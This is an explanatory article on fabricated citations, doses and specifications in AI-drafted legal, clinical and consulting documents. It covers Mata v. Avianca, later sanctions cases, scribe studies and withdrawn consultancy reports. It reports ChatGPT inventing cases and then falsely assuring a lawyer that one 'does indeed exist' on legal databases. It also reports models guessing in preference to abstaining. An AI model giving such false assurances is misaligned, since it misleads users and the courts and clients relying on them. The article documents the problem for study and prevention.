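# Fabricated citations, doses and specifications in AI-generated professional documents

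## What a fabricated reference, dose or specification is

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text on almost any subject, but some of the details are made up, such as a court case, a journal article, the strength of a tablet or the load rating of a bolt. Lawyers, doctors, researchers, engineers and consultants now draft documents with these programs and sign them, so invented details end up in court files, medical records and published papers.

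In a well-known instance from March 2023, lawyers for a passenger suing the airline Avianca in a New York federal court filed a brief responding to Avianca's argument that he had sued too late. The brief relied on "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)", supposedly a decision of a federal appeals court. No such decision exists. Steven Schwartz, who wrote the brief, had taken it from ChatGPT. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the order sanctioning the lawyers, Judge Castel recorded that the appeals court's clerk had confirmed the ruling was not authentic and that no Varghese had been a party there since electronic filing began in 2010.

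### What counts as fabrication

A fabrication is a specific item in a text (a source, quotation, number or event) that a model produced with no basis in fact or in the material its user supplied. It is one kind of hallucination, the usual technical name for plausible but false model output. Writers use that word loosely, and *AI Hallucinations* (2024) lists more than 170 definitions. One includes mathematical errors, while another covers only credible-looking inventions such as fictitious citations.

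Counts of hallucinations can include errors other than fabrications. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check 450 clinical notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 drafted from consultation transcripts. The doctors marked a sentence as a hallucination if the transcript gave no evidence for it. Of the 191 hallucinations they found, 82 were fabrications, 56 were negations, which contradicted the consultation, and the rest got a context or a cause wrong.

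A non-existent citation refers to a case, paper or standard that nobody published, like Varghese. A corrupted citation refers to a real source but gets details wrong, such as the author, year or volume. When the court ordered the lawyers to produce Varghese, they filed an excerpt that ChatGPT had also written. The excerpt cited two real cases with the right volume number but the wrong law report and page. It gave Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines as 516 F.3d 1237 instead of 516 U.S. 217, and In re BDC 56 LLC as 330 B.R. 466 instead of 330 F.3d 111.

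A misattributed citation refers to a real source that does not support the point. The same excerpt cited In re Rimstat, with the correct volume and page, on the effect of a bankruptcy, but Rimstat is about sanctions for attorney misconduct. The categories overlap (the real Zicherman does not address bankruptcy stays either), and one document can contain all of them. *AI Hallucination Cases*, researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions, lists ten fabricated authorities, seven misrepresented ones and one false quotation for Mata alone. A real case that a later court has overturned is a separate problem, which Hicks (2026) lists as "bad law" in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

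The same distinctions apply to engineering standards. Eurocode 3, the European standard for steel structures, covers joints in Part 1-8 and fatigue in Part 1-9. Citing a clause that the standard does not contain produces a non-existent citation, giving the wrong edition year produces a corrupted one, and citing Part 1-8 for a fatigue limit is misattribution.

An omission is something that should be in the document and is missing. Researchers count omissions separately, but leaving out a contraindication may do as much damage as inventing a fact, according to the review *Large language models in healthcare*. In the GPT-4 notes, the doctors judged 44 percent of hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment, against 17 percent of omissions. But there were far more omissions, so serious omissions outnumbered serious hallucinations, 286 to 84.

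Transcription errors are harder to distinguish from fabrication. An AI scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note from it. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a test on simulated medication histories, a scribe that also used video recorded a strength of 145 mg as 160 mg, and the combination drug dutasteride/tamsulosin as solifenacin/tamsulosin. These were transcription errors because the consultation contained the correct strength and drug name. If it had contained no strength, 160 mg would have been a fabrication, and a reader with only the finished note could not tell which had happened. In engineering, miscopying a digit from a datasheet is a transcription error, while supplying a value when there was no datasheet is fabrication.

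The source can also be wrong. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, one commercial scribe carried 11 of 20 interpreter errors into its notes and another carried 12. A note that faithfully records a mistranslation is false, but the model did not invent the error.

### How a language model writes a reference or a dose

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually one of the most probable, adds it to the text and runs the model again. No step in this process looks anything up unless someone has connected a search tool.

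The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of web pages, books and papers. In post-training, developers train it further on examples, ratings and graded tasks to make it helpful, harmless and honest.

Pretraining text contains many citations in a few formats, so the form of a citation is easy to predict, but the details of a particular citation may appear in that text only a few times or never. Nobody recorded the probabilities ChatGPT computed for the Varghese citation, but it is fairly easy to reconstruct what would have made each part of it likely.

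| Field | What makes it likely | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| Varghese v. | A request for a case calls for a surname and "v." | No party of that name in the court since 2010 |
| China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd. | Schwartz had asked about claims against airlines | No such decision |
| 925 | A volume number of up to three digits comes next | A real volume, with decisions from 2019 |
| F.3d | The usual series for federal appeals decisions | The right series for this court |
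| 1339 | A page number always follows the series | The citation belongs to J.D. v. Azar, which starts on page 1291 |
| (11th Cir. 2019) | A court and a year always close the citation | A real court, and a year that fits the volume |

Every field in the fabricated case citation is correctly formatted, and the volume, series, court and year are consistent with one another. But the named case does not appear on the cited page. Only a record of a real case could correctly match the names to a page.

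Experiments support this account. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine models write 108,000 computer-science references from memory in eight citation styles. Style had no measurable effect on the error rate. Author names were the least accurate field. When asked for fifteen references at a time, no model got the names right in more than 14 percent of them.

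Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, looked at which real papers a model can recall. He checked 100 references from GPT-4.1 by hand: 15 were correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched nothing. Accuracy rose with the number of times other authors had cited the paper, which Niimi uses as a stand-in for how often it appears in the training text. Recall began to take over from invention at around 90 citations and became almost word-perfect at around 1,250. Titles and first authors came right earliest. Co-authors and journal names needed roughly a thousand citations, volume and page numbers stayed unreliable even for famous papers, and the year showed no relation to citation count at all. (The sample is small and covers one model, so the thresholds are rough.)

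Niimi also describes an invented marketing reference in which the journal, some of the authors and the start of the title come from different real works. It is probably most useful to think of a fabricated reference this way, as a blend of real pieces with numbers filling the remaining places.

Models produce doses and technical values in the same way. In a treatment plan, a drug's name is nearly always followed by a number, a unit and a frequency. The model can copy the dose from the transcript if the doctor said it aloud. Otherwise, the most probable continuation is a common dose for that drug, regardless of what this patient takes. Similarly, a model writing a specification is likely to give the strength of a common grade of steel, whether or not that grade is used on site. These errors can occur even without random choice among tokens. Asgari and colleagues ran GPT-4 at temperature 0,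 which makes the software take the most probable token each time, and still found their 191 hallucinations.

One remedy is retrieval, in which the developer or user gives the model documents found by a search so that it doesn't write from memory alone. This helps, but the model still generates its output token by token. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models web search and asked for the full references of 931 named papers. Only 50.9 percent of the references were correct in every field.

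Another remedy is abstention, where the model answers "I don't know" or leaves a value blank. Asgari and colleagues told GPT-4 in several prompts to write "NOT MENTIONED" where the transcript had no relevant information. Models do not reliably abstain when given the option. Niimi invited the model to leave any uncertain field blank, and 85 of his 100 references still contained errors. He notes that post-training can strengthen this preference for guessing when it penalises "I don't know" and rewards confident, well-formed answers.

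### Why specialist documents are exposed

Professional documents need exact specifics, and asking a chatbot for them seems to bring out fabrication. Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit on the claim. The answer was legally doubtful, but it cited no cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and the chatbot, in Castel's words, "complied by making them up".

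Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found the same pattern across ten models and four fields, including structural engineering. His software detected no formal citations in 3,030 answers to questions that did not ask for references, though it used a stricter detector for these answers and may have missed some. When the prompts asked for references, between 11.4 and 56.8 percent of the references the models gave, depending on the model, did not match any record well enough to count as real. Naser concludes that prompting induces the fabrication. Lawyers and engineers cannot avoid the problem by leaving out authorities and values, because their documents need them.

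A reader also cannot tell from the wording that a specific detail is false. An expert may notice a wrong argument because it conflicts with something they know, but few experts know which page a paper starts on. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found a reference in the computing-education literature that lists prominent scholars in the field who did not write the paper, and a page of a 2023 conference volume where no paper starts. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 fabricated citations from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. All of them failed in several ways, and 29 percent had, as a secondary feature, a valid link or identifier belonging to another work. Someone who checks only that the link opens will find nothing wrong. *For the record*, a review of voice software in healthcare, observes that AI-drafted clinical notes read fluently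 but can contain errors serious enough to change a patient's treatment.

Peter LoDuca signed the Varghese brief under penalty of perjury. He had read none of the authorities in it, trusted a colleague of more than twenty-five years, and reviewed the text for style: "I was basically looking for a flow". By signing, he indicated to the court that a lawyer vouched for the citations, but nobody had read the cases.

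### Why the rates do not compare

Rates per sentence, per reference, per document and per question cannot be compared directly, even when all of them are called a "hallucination rate". The same data can give very different figures. In Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, 16.4 percent of fields were wrong, but 49.1 percent of references had at least one error. Most of the wrong fields were missing, and only 1.8 percent of all fields held fabricated values.

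Asgari and colleagues counted hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47 percent) and omissions in 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45 percent). The omission rate is a little over twice the hallucination rate, but the two rates have different denominators. The average note had about nine times as many omissions as hallucinations.

Converting a per-sentence hallucination rate into a per-note rate requires knowing how long the notes are and how the hallucinations are distributed among them. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so if hallucinations occurred independently, the share of notes with at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹, or about 35 percent. But they were clustered, with 54 of the 191 coming from a single experiment with 25 notes. The true share is therefore probably lower, though it can't be calculated from the published totals.

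Definitions vary as well. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* found that five scribes missed or misrecorded 26.3 percent of key clinical elements. This rate is not directly comparable with GPT-4's in Asgari's study, because it covers only the important content and about three quarters of the errors were omissions. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* counted whole responses and defined hallucinations to include any clinically inaccurate information. It found them in 50 of 1,469 responses. Across studies of medical summaries, *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports rates from 1.47 to 61.6 percent.

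### Kinds of evidence

Audits of published papers find false references but not their causes. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, note that a large biomedical audit could not rule out paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) or deliberate manipulation. Audits can also flag references by mistake. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdrew its earlier figure of 17 percent untraceable references after a re-audit showed that errors in reading PDF files had created apparent hallucinations.

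| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Court judgments | What a party filed, how the false item got there, and the penalty | How often it happens, since courts rule only on what someone caught |
| Corrections and withdrawn reports | Errors that got past an organisation's own review | Errors nobody noticed; often, whether a model wrote them |
| Counts and audits | Scale and trends across many documents | The cause of a particular error |
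| Clinical studies | Errors against a transcript or recording, and their likely harm | Rates in routine care, where the consultations are simulated |
| Engineering tests | Whether a model gives the right value or clause when the answer is known | How many wrong values reach signed designs |
| Controlled experiments | The effect of changing the model, the prompt or access to search | What professionals catch before they sign |
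| Theory | Why a training method favours guessing | How often a given model will guess wrong in practice |

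## Fabricated material in court filings and the sanctions that followed

Court judgments contain the fullest accounts of how fabricated material gets into professional work, because judges can make the person who signed a document explain it under oath. Mata v. Avianca, in which lawyers cited the non-existent Varghese decision, was the first such case to become widely known, and judges still cite it when they set penalties.

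### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued over a knee injury from a metal serving cart on a flight to New York. His lawyers, who included Schwartz and LoDuca, worked mainly in state courts, and their research subscription gave limited access to federal cases. So Schwartz used ChatGPT, which he assumed was a kind of search engine. LoDuca filed the brief for him on 1 March 2023, and it cited six decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

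Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and they listed seven by name. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but did nothing because, he later testified, he thought the cases might be unpublished or hard to access. Judge Castel also searched for the cases, could not find several of them, and in April ordered LoDuca to file copies.

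LoDuca asked for more time, falsely saying that he was on vacation, when Schwartz was the one going away. On 25 April LoDuca filed an affidavit that Schwartz had drafted and attached text for all but one of the decisions, including the six that ChatGPT had written.

The six fake opinions were poor forgeries. Castel called the legal analysis in Varghese gibberish. The opinion began as a claim for the wrongful death of George Varghese and turned into a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight from Bangkok, so anyone who read its opening passages would have seen that something was wrong. Another, Miller v. United Airlines, applied a treaty on international flights to the real 1991 crash of a domestic flight. A third confused the District of Columbia with Washington state and cited itself as precedent.

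Schwartz had already looked for the full text of Varghese and found nothing, but he did not tell the court. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. He admitted the truth only on 25 May, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why the court should not punish him.

Castel punished this persistence more than the original error, partly because of the legal standard he had to meet. When an opponent asks for sanctions, the lawyer gets 21 days to withdraw the filing, and after that the court need only find the conduct unreasonable. When a judge raises the matter himself, as Castel did, his circuit requires subjective bad faith. Sloppy research would not have met that standard. Castel found bad faith in Schwartz's silence about the failed search, in his claim that ChatGPT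 had merely supplemented his research when it was his only source, and in the vacation story. He wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had told the truth when Avianca or the court first questioned the cases. Castel also found bad faith in the first filing because LoDuca had signed it without making any inquiry.

The two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 between them. They also had to send the order, with a letter, to Mata and to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. Castel awarded no legal fees because Avianca had not asked for them. He did not order an apology because he thought a compelled one would be insincere. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm at the sanctions stage accidentally listed three of the fake cases as authorities in their brief. They caught the mistake themselves, but Castel used it to show how easily such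 cases could spread.

### Later cases

Fabrications in court filings can include testimony as well as case law. In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court held Stephen Aarons in contempt over a brief for Oscar Sandoval, who is appealing a murder conviction and a life sentence. *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) reported that Aarons had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". The brief quoted four witnesses who do not exist, including two police officers. According to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), it also attributed false testimony to three real people and misrepresented two real decisions. Aarons admitted that he had checked neither the facts nor the law.

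Unlike Schwartz in Mata, who asked ChatGPT for cases from memory, Aarons supplied the record and still got invented witnesses. Looking up the citations would not have exposed them, since only the trial record shows who testified. The justices fined Aarons $5,000, referred him to the disciplinary board and barred him from appearing before them until the board finishes. They also struck out all the briefs, so a public defender now has to start the appeal again.

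In *Capital Standard, LLC v. U.S. Bank National Association*, a Florida appeal over a property dispute, the court documented 46 hallucinations in the briefs of one lawyer, Kenneth Keefe (Rothstein-Youakim, 2026). Most were misattributed citations or invented quotations from real cases. For example, Keefe cited a decision about whether a houseboat qualified for a homestead exemption as authority on good-faith buyers. Only one of the examples in the opinion is a case that does not exist. After the bank's lawyers pointed out that Keefe had misdescribed two of the cited decisions, his next brief added fifteen more errors. He blamed an AI research tool but did not name it. The opinion quotes a warning from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that errors involving real cases may prove more dangerous than invented cases because they are easier to miss.

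In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), Judge Sharion Aycock of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi described how lawyers on both sides of a contract dispute cited non-existent cases. Tom Withers, a lawyer, was suing the city over legal fees. The city's lawyers cited four non-existent cases across two briefs, one of which disputed the size of a bill for Withers's attorney fees. Withers's lawyers cited two non-existent cases in their reply to the other brief. Kathleen Wilson, for Withers, had used a drafting program called First Drafts. Kathryn Williams, for the city, had used research software built for the states where her firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi.

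All four lawyers in the case learned from the court that their own filings contained fabricated citations. Courts normally expect each side to check the authorities the other cites. This check worked in Mata and the Florida appeal, but it seems to fail when neither side reads the cases.

In March 2026, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Tennessee and three nearby states, imposed heavier penalties in Whiting v. City of Athens. It fined the appellant's side $15,000 and ordered counsel to pay all of the other side's legal fees. The lawyers had objected to the order asking them to explain. The State Bar of Michigan's *Whiting v. City of Athens, TN* (2026), a summary of the decision, lists attorney-client privilege among the issues, along with a claim that the order came from improper private communications.

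Prosecutors have also filed invented authorities. In England a Crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. In California, defence lawyers found fabricated citations in a brief from the Nevada County district attorney. According to the Daily Journal's *Prosecutor accused of AI hallucinations in habeas brief*, their petition alleges that a supervisor in the prosecutor's office insisted the authorities were real and suggested that the defence lawyer might face discipline for seeking sanctions. The appeals court denied sanctions without giving reasons, but in January 2026 the state's Supreme Court told it to reconsider. The Daily Journal's *California Supreme Court steps in on AI-hallucinated prosecutor brief* (2026) called the case the first of its kind to reach the justices.

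Fabricated citations have also appeared in expert evidence. Minnesota defended its law on election deepfakes with a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation. He had drafted it with help from GPT-4o, and it cited two articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. The judge excluded the declaration in January 2025, after the other side noticed the errors.

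Judges have issued fabricated material too. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers in the cases questioned them. Neals's opinion contained invented quotations, and Wingate's order named parties who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The judges later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity in the other. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order that relied on non-existent decisions. One party's lawyer had apparently drafted it. An appeals court threw the order out in June 2025 and fined the lawyer $2,500.

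### The duties behind a signature

The main rule in US federal courts is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs or files a paper certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. The duty continues after filing, so a lawyer who keeps relying on a brief after learning that its cases are fake breaks the rule again. A firm normally shares responsibility for what its lawyers sign.

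Courts disagree about the state of mind that a sanction requires. Judge Castel required a finding of bad faith. Judge Aycock, in a different circuit, applied an objective test under Rule 11, asking whether the lawyer had made a reasonable inquiry before signing. For the two lawyers who had used AI, she also relied on the court's inherent power to sanction abuse of its process. That power ordinarily requires bad faith, and she found that both had acted in bad faith.

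State rules differ in wording but impose much the same duty. Florida lawyers already certified that they had read each document and believed there were good grounds for it. Claims Journal's *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) reported that, under an explicit rule in place since June 2026, the signer represents that the authorities exist and are accurately cited. Rothstein-Youakim thinks this only spells out what the old certification meant.

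These duties apply whether or not a model wrote the text. A California appeals court fined Fahim Farivar $7,500 over fabricated quotations and misstated cases without deciding whether AI had produced them. Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025) reports the judges' reasoning that the person who signs a filing is responsible for its content either way.

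Professional codes in England forbid barristers and solicitors from misleading the court. In June 2025 the High Court applied this duty in two cases it heard together. In Ayinde, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a claim against a London council. In Al-Haroun, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's research. The judges referred the lawyers to their regulators and decided against contempt proceedings, but warned that in the worst cases a court could involve the police.

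Lawyers often argue in their defence that the legal point was right even though the case was fake. Williams argued this in Mississippi, and Aycock gave her no credit for it. Aycock quoted a federal court in Alabama that had called such an outcome "a stroke of pure luck". The Alabama court reasoned that a lighter sanction would encourage lawyers who already feel sure of the law to skip checking their citations.

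### The range of sanctions

The mildest response is a warning. In March 2026 a Florida appeals court admonished a man who had represented himself. The court quoted an AI-generated limerick to make its point, as Arnold reported in *Fla. Appeals Panel Turns Poetic In Warning About AI Misuse* (2026). Lawyers more often pay a fine, the other side's legal fees, or both. Rothstein-Youakim surveyed these penalties before setting Keefe's, and the following examples come from her opinion.

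| Case | Penalty | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin v. Costco (New York, 2025) | $1,000 fine | Lower than in many similar cases because of candour and regret |
| Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio (Oregon, 2025) | $2,000 fine | $500 for each false citation, $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law |
| Wadsworth v. Walmart (Wyoming, 2025) | $3,000 and $1,000 fines | The larger for the drafter, the smaller for each lawyer who also signed |
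| Noland v. Land of the Free (California, 2025) | $10,000 fine | "Conservative", because the conduct was unintentional and counsel showed remorse |
| Whiting v. City of Athens (Sixth Circuit, 2026) | $15,000 fine | Plus all of the other side's legal fees |
| In re Kenney (Louisiana, 2025) | $1,368 in fees | Part of the defendant's legal fees |
| Grymes Development v. Fodera (New York, 2025) | $16,993 in fees | Two awards, for answering one motion |
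| Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort (Alabama, 2026) | $55,597 in fees | For time spent answering misstatements of law |

Keefe was fined $1,500, which Rothstein-Youakim considered relatively lenient. He also had to pay the bank's fees for responding to his first set of false citations.

Fee awards can easily exceed fines. They also vary more, because they depend on how much work the fabrications caused and how much of that work the court counts. A New York order came to nearly $39,000. The Sixth Circuit made counsel pay all the fees, whereas Arizona's Court of Appeals awarded only those traceable to the fake citations, according to Kiowa County Press' *Arizona Court of Appeals*.

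Courts often refer lawyers to the bar as well as imposing a financial penalty, and a few errors can be enough. In Russell v. Mells, the judges referred a defence lawyer to The Florida Bar over a filing that contained one apparently hallucinated case and two misquoted ones, as the Volokh Conspiracy's *Self-Represented Plaintiff Files Lawsuit, Court Spots AI-Hallucinated Citations* (2025) reports. Some courts suspend lawyers directly. A federal court in Florida suspended Thomas Neusom for a year in March 2024, as The Florida Bar reported, and in June 2026 the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers who had defended non-existent cases and fabricated quotations as typos. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* notes that the panel had no patience for that defence.

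Aycock removed all four lawyers from the Withers case and barred Wilson and Williams from her district for two years. She fined Wilson $2,500, Williams $3,500, and the two local lawyers $1,000 each. She had already cancelled the March trial. Withers and the city had 60 days to find new counsel.

The consequences fall even more on clients when a court ends the case. In Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, a trademark dispute in New York, the judge entered a default judgment against the defendant, so it lost without a decision on the merits. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* attributes this to a lawyer who obscured and repeated his errors. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that lists court orders on AI, records a Florida case in which the judge struck the complaint and dismissed the action without prejudice, so the plaintiff could in principle sue again.

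### What raises or lowers the penalty

Candour seems to matter most. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in Fletcher v. Experian in early 2026 and said a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have received less. In Colorado, two lawyers for Mike Lindell, MyPillow's chief executive, paid $3,000 each after failing to explain how defective citations had got into their drafts, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers for MyPillow CEO sanctioned over fake citations and draft brief explanation*. The New Mexico justices thought Aarons lacked remorse. He had not told his client about the false testimony or the contempt proceedings and, according to Bot Mutiny, said he had told only Sandoval's family that there was "a problem with a brief".

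The court penalized Keefe separately for the error and for his response to it, which is unusual. It charged him $1,000 for misusing AI and $500 for answering a detailed order late. He had ignored the order for more than a month, then said that he had missed it while preparing for a trip to Japan.

Repeated errors count against people with and without lawyers. Aycock treated Wilson's errors across several filings as a pattern. In Ferris v. Amazon, also in northern Mississippi, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited one non-existent case. After Amazon pointed it out, he filed a motion citing six more, according to Ropes & Gray. The judge found that he had violated Rule 11.

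Lawyers who rely on someone else's work must still check it, though they may be fined less. In a case the Volokh Conspiracy covered in 2025, a New Mexico lawyer filed a brief with fake cases written by a contract attorney he had hired through the service LAWCLERK. He paid $1,500 and had to report himself to two state bars. Another lawyer paid $3,000 after a court described her failure as one of "delegation, diligence, and response", in an order that Ropes & Gray lists.

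Sanctions are harder to decide for local counsel. Out-of-state lawyers need a local lawyer to sponsor them, and that lawyer often signs briefs that someone else wrote. Neither local lawyer in Withers knew about the AI. One had discussed the drafts with Wilson but had not checked the citations, and the other had not read the documents to which he let Williams add his signature. Aycock called both negligent but found no bad faith. She gave them credit for reporting themselves to the bar but still removed and fined them. A Delaware court was more lenient, fining two lawyers but not local counsel. Aycock's approach fits the purpose of sponsorship better, since her district's rules make the resident attorney responsible for the conduct of the case. It also makes sponsorship more expensive, because someone has to pay for the time spent checking another firm's brief.

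Ignoring a firm's safeguards can count against a lawyer. Williams was a partner at a firm that required its lawyers to verify the software's output, and Aycock treated her disregard of the policy as evidence of bad faith.

Courts often warn people without lawyers first, but Rule 11 covers them too. RumbergerKirk's *Sounding Right, Being Wrong* describes a Florida court that dismissed a litigant's appeals and barred him from further filings in the related cases unless a member of the bar reviewed and signed them. For someone who cannot afford a lawyer, that restriction is probably a heavier penalty than most fines. The Arizona judges, who sanction fake citations regardless of intent, acknowledged that AI tools could help such people, provided they check the cases.

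### What judgments leave out

Courts rule only on errors that someone caught, usually by looking up a citation. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent non-existent citations, which a search can expose in seconds, and underrepresent misattributed ones, which can be found only by reading the cited case. Keefe's opponents raised problems with two of his authorities, and the court then documented 46.

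Judgments also often do not identify the tool. The record does not name Williams's software, and Neusom said only that he "may have used artificial intelligence". In the English Ayinde case, the barrister denied using AI, and the judges concluded that she had either used it anyway or deliberately included fake citations. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit likewise suspected AI in a 2026 case but did not decide whether counsel had made up the authorities. Even when a lawyer names ChatGPT, the version and settings rarely appear. These cases therefore cannot show which models fabricate most, or whether newer ones fabricate less.

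### Whether sanctions deter

Rule 11 limits a penalty to what deterrence requires. Castel thought $5,000 was enough, given the publicity and the lawyers' embarrassment. The case for this approach is that most lawyers care about their reputations, and clients who search for them will find a published order with their name on it. Bloomberg Law's *California Appeals Court Blasts Lawyer for AI-Generated Quotes* (2025) reported that California's Court of Appeal published its Noland opinion "as a warning". Nearly all the quotations in the opening brief in that case were fabricated.

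Lawyers kept submitting fabricated material despite the sanctions. In October 2023, a federal judge in New Mexico believed he was dealing with only the second such filing in a federal court, according to Government Technology. By August 2026, Charlotin's database listed 497 US cases involving lawyers. In the Alabama case Johnson v. Dunn, Judge Anna Manasco reasoned in July 2025 that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would not be so many cases to cite. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case.

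The rising number of cases is limited evidence that sanctions don't deter lawyers. The number could rise even if sanctions made each user more careful, because far more lawyers use AI than in 2023 and more judges and opponents know to check for fakes. Nobody has counted the briefs that lawyers checked because they had read about Mata.

Wilson apologised to Aycock at a hearing on 20 January 2026. On 16 and 18 March she filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that cited non-existent cases and statutes, and the court sanctioned her in April. A public hearing, with sanctions pending, was not enough to make her look up her citations. The case does not show that fines fail to deter, because Aycock did not penalise her until June.

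Many sanctioned lawyers say they did not know AI could invent cases. Keefe, Wilson and Aarons all said something like this, and the judges were unsympathetic. If they were telling the truth, a bigger fine would not have deterred them, because they did not know they were taking a risk. But Williams had attended training on AI in 2025, her firm had a written rule, and she still did not check. For lawyers like her, the chance of being caught probably matters more than the size of the fine, because checking takes time on every brief and the penalty comes only if somebody else looks up the cases.

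Courts have more control over how severely they punish fabrication than over how often they detect it, and some are raising the penalties. Rothstein-Youakim warned that her court may be less lenient with the next lawyer. Courts can still increase fines, fee awards and suspensions substantially, and these penalize the person who signed the filing. Dismissal and default are harder to justify as deterrents, at least when the client had no part in the filing.

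## Reports and bids by consultancies, governments and contractors

The judge and the opposing party have reasons to check the sources cited in a court filing. A consultancy's report or a contractor's bid often has no such reader, and usually nobody can make the author explain an invented source under oath. These cases are therefore less well documented, and for most of them the public has the firm's statement but does not know how the false material got into the document.

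### Reports for governments

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The 237-page report came out on 4 July 2025. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* says the non-existent references were discovered in August, when a researcher raised the alarm. Deloitte's corrected version removed an invented quotation from a federal court judge and references to non-existent reports attributed to real experts in law and software engineering, according to Fortune (2025). It also disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Accounting Times reported that the department had licensed and hosted the tool.

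The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations posted the new version on 3 October, which Region noted was the Friday before a long weekend in much of the country. Deloitte had to refund part of its A$440,000 fee. Senator Deborah O'Neill wanted the whole fee refunded, according to the Australian Financial Review's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The department's web page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that another corrected version replaced the October version in February 2026.

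Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar problem with a health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador. The province paid nearly C$1.6 million for the 526-page plan and published it in May 2025. In November a local news outlet, the Independent, found that it cited made-up papers, some attributed to real researchers who said they had never worked together. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes a nonexistent paper attributed to Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor in Nova Scotia, and six co-authors, only three of whom she had worked with.

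Deloitte Canada said that AI had not written the report but was "selectively used to support a small number of research citations". It promised to correct the citations and stood by its recommendations. AB magazine, an accountancy body's journal, reports that the firm later submitted an amended report. When Paoli wrote, nobody had announced a refund.

Governments have also published documents with fabricated citations. In *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, Bhattacharya (2026) collected five cases of AI-generated text or citations in official or quasi-official papers, including South Africa's draft AI policy. Some of the studies cited in a US federal report on children's health do not exist. In May 2025 the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed the report's citation errors on "formatting issues".

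### Reports written to attract clients

Consulting firms also publish free reports to advertise their expertise. EY Canada recalled one on loyalty points in May 2026, after an investigation found that up to 60 percent of its references were hallucinated. A month later KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had told the Financial Times that the KPMG report described their AI systems incorrectly. KPMG said it was investigating.

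GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, revealed the errors in both reports. Its *Chasing the Hallucinations* examines each of the KPMG report's 45 citations. Only five were accurate. Of the rest, 28 seemed to point to a real source but had a wrong title, author or date, and 12 were too vague to trace.

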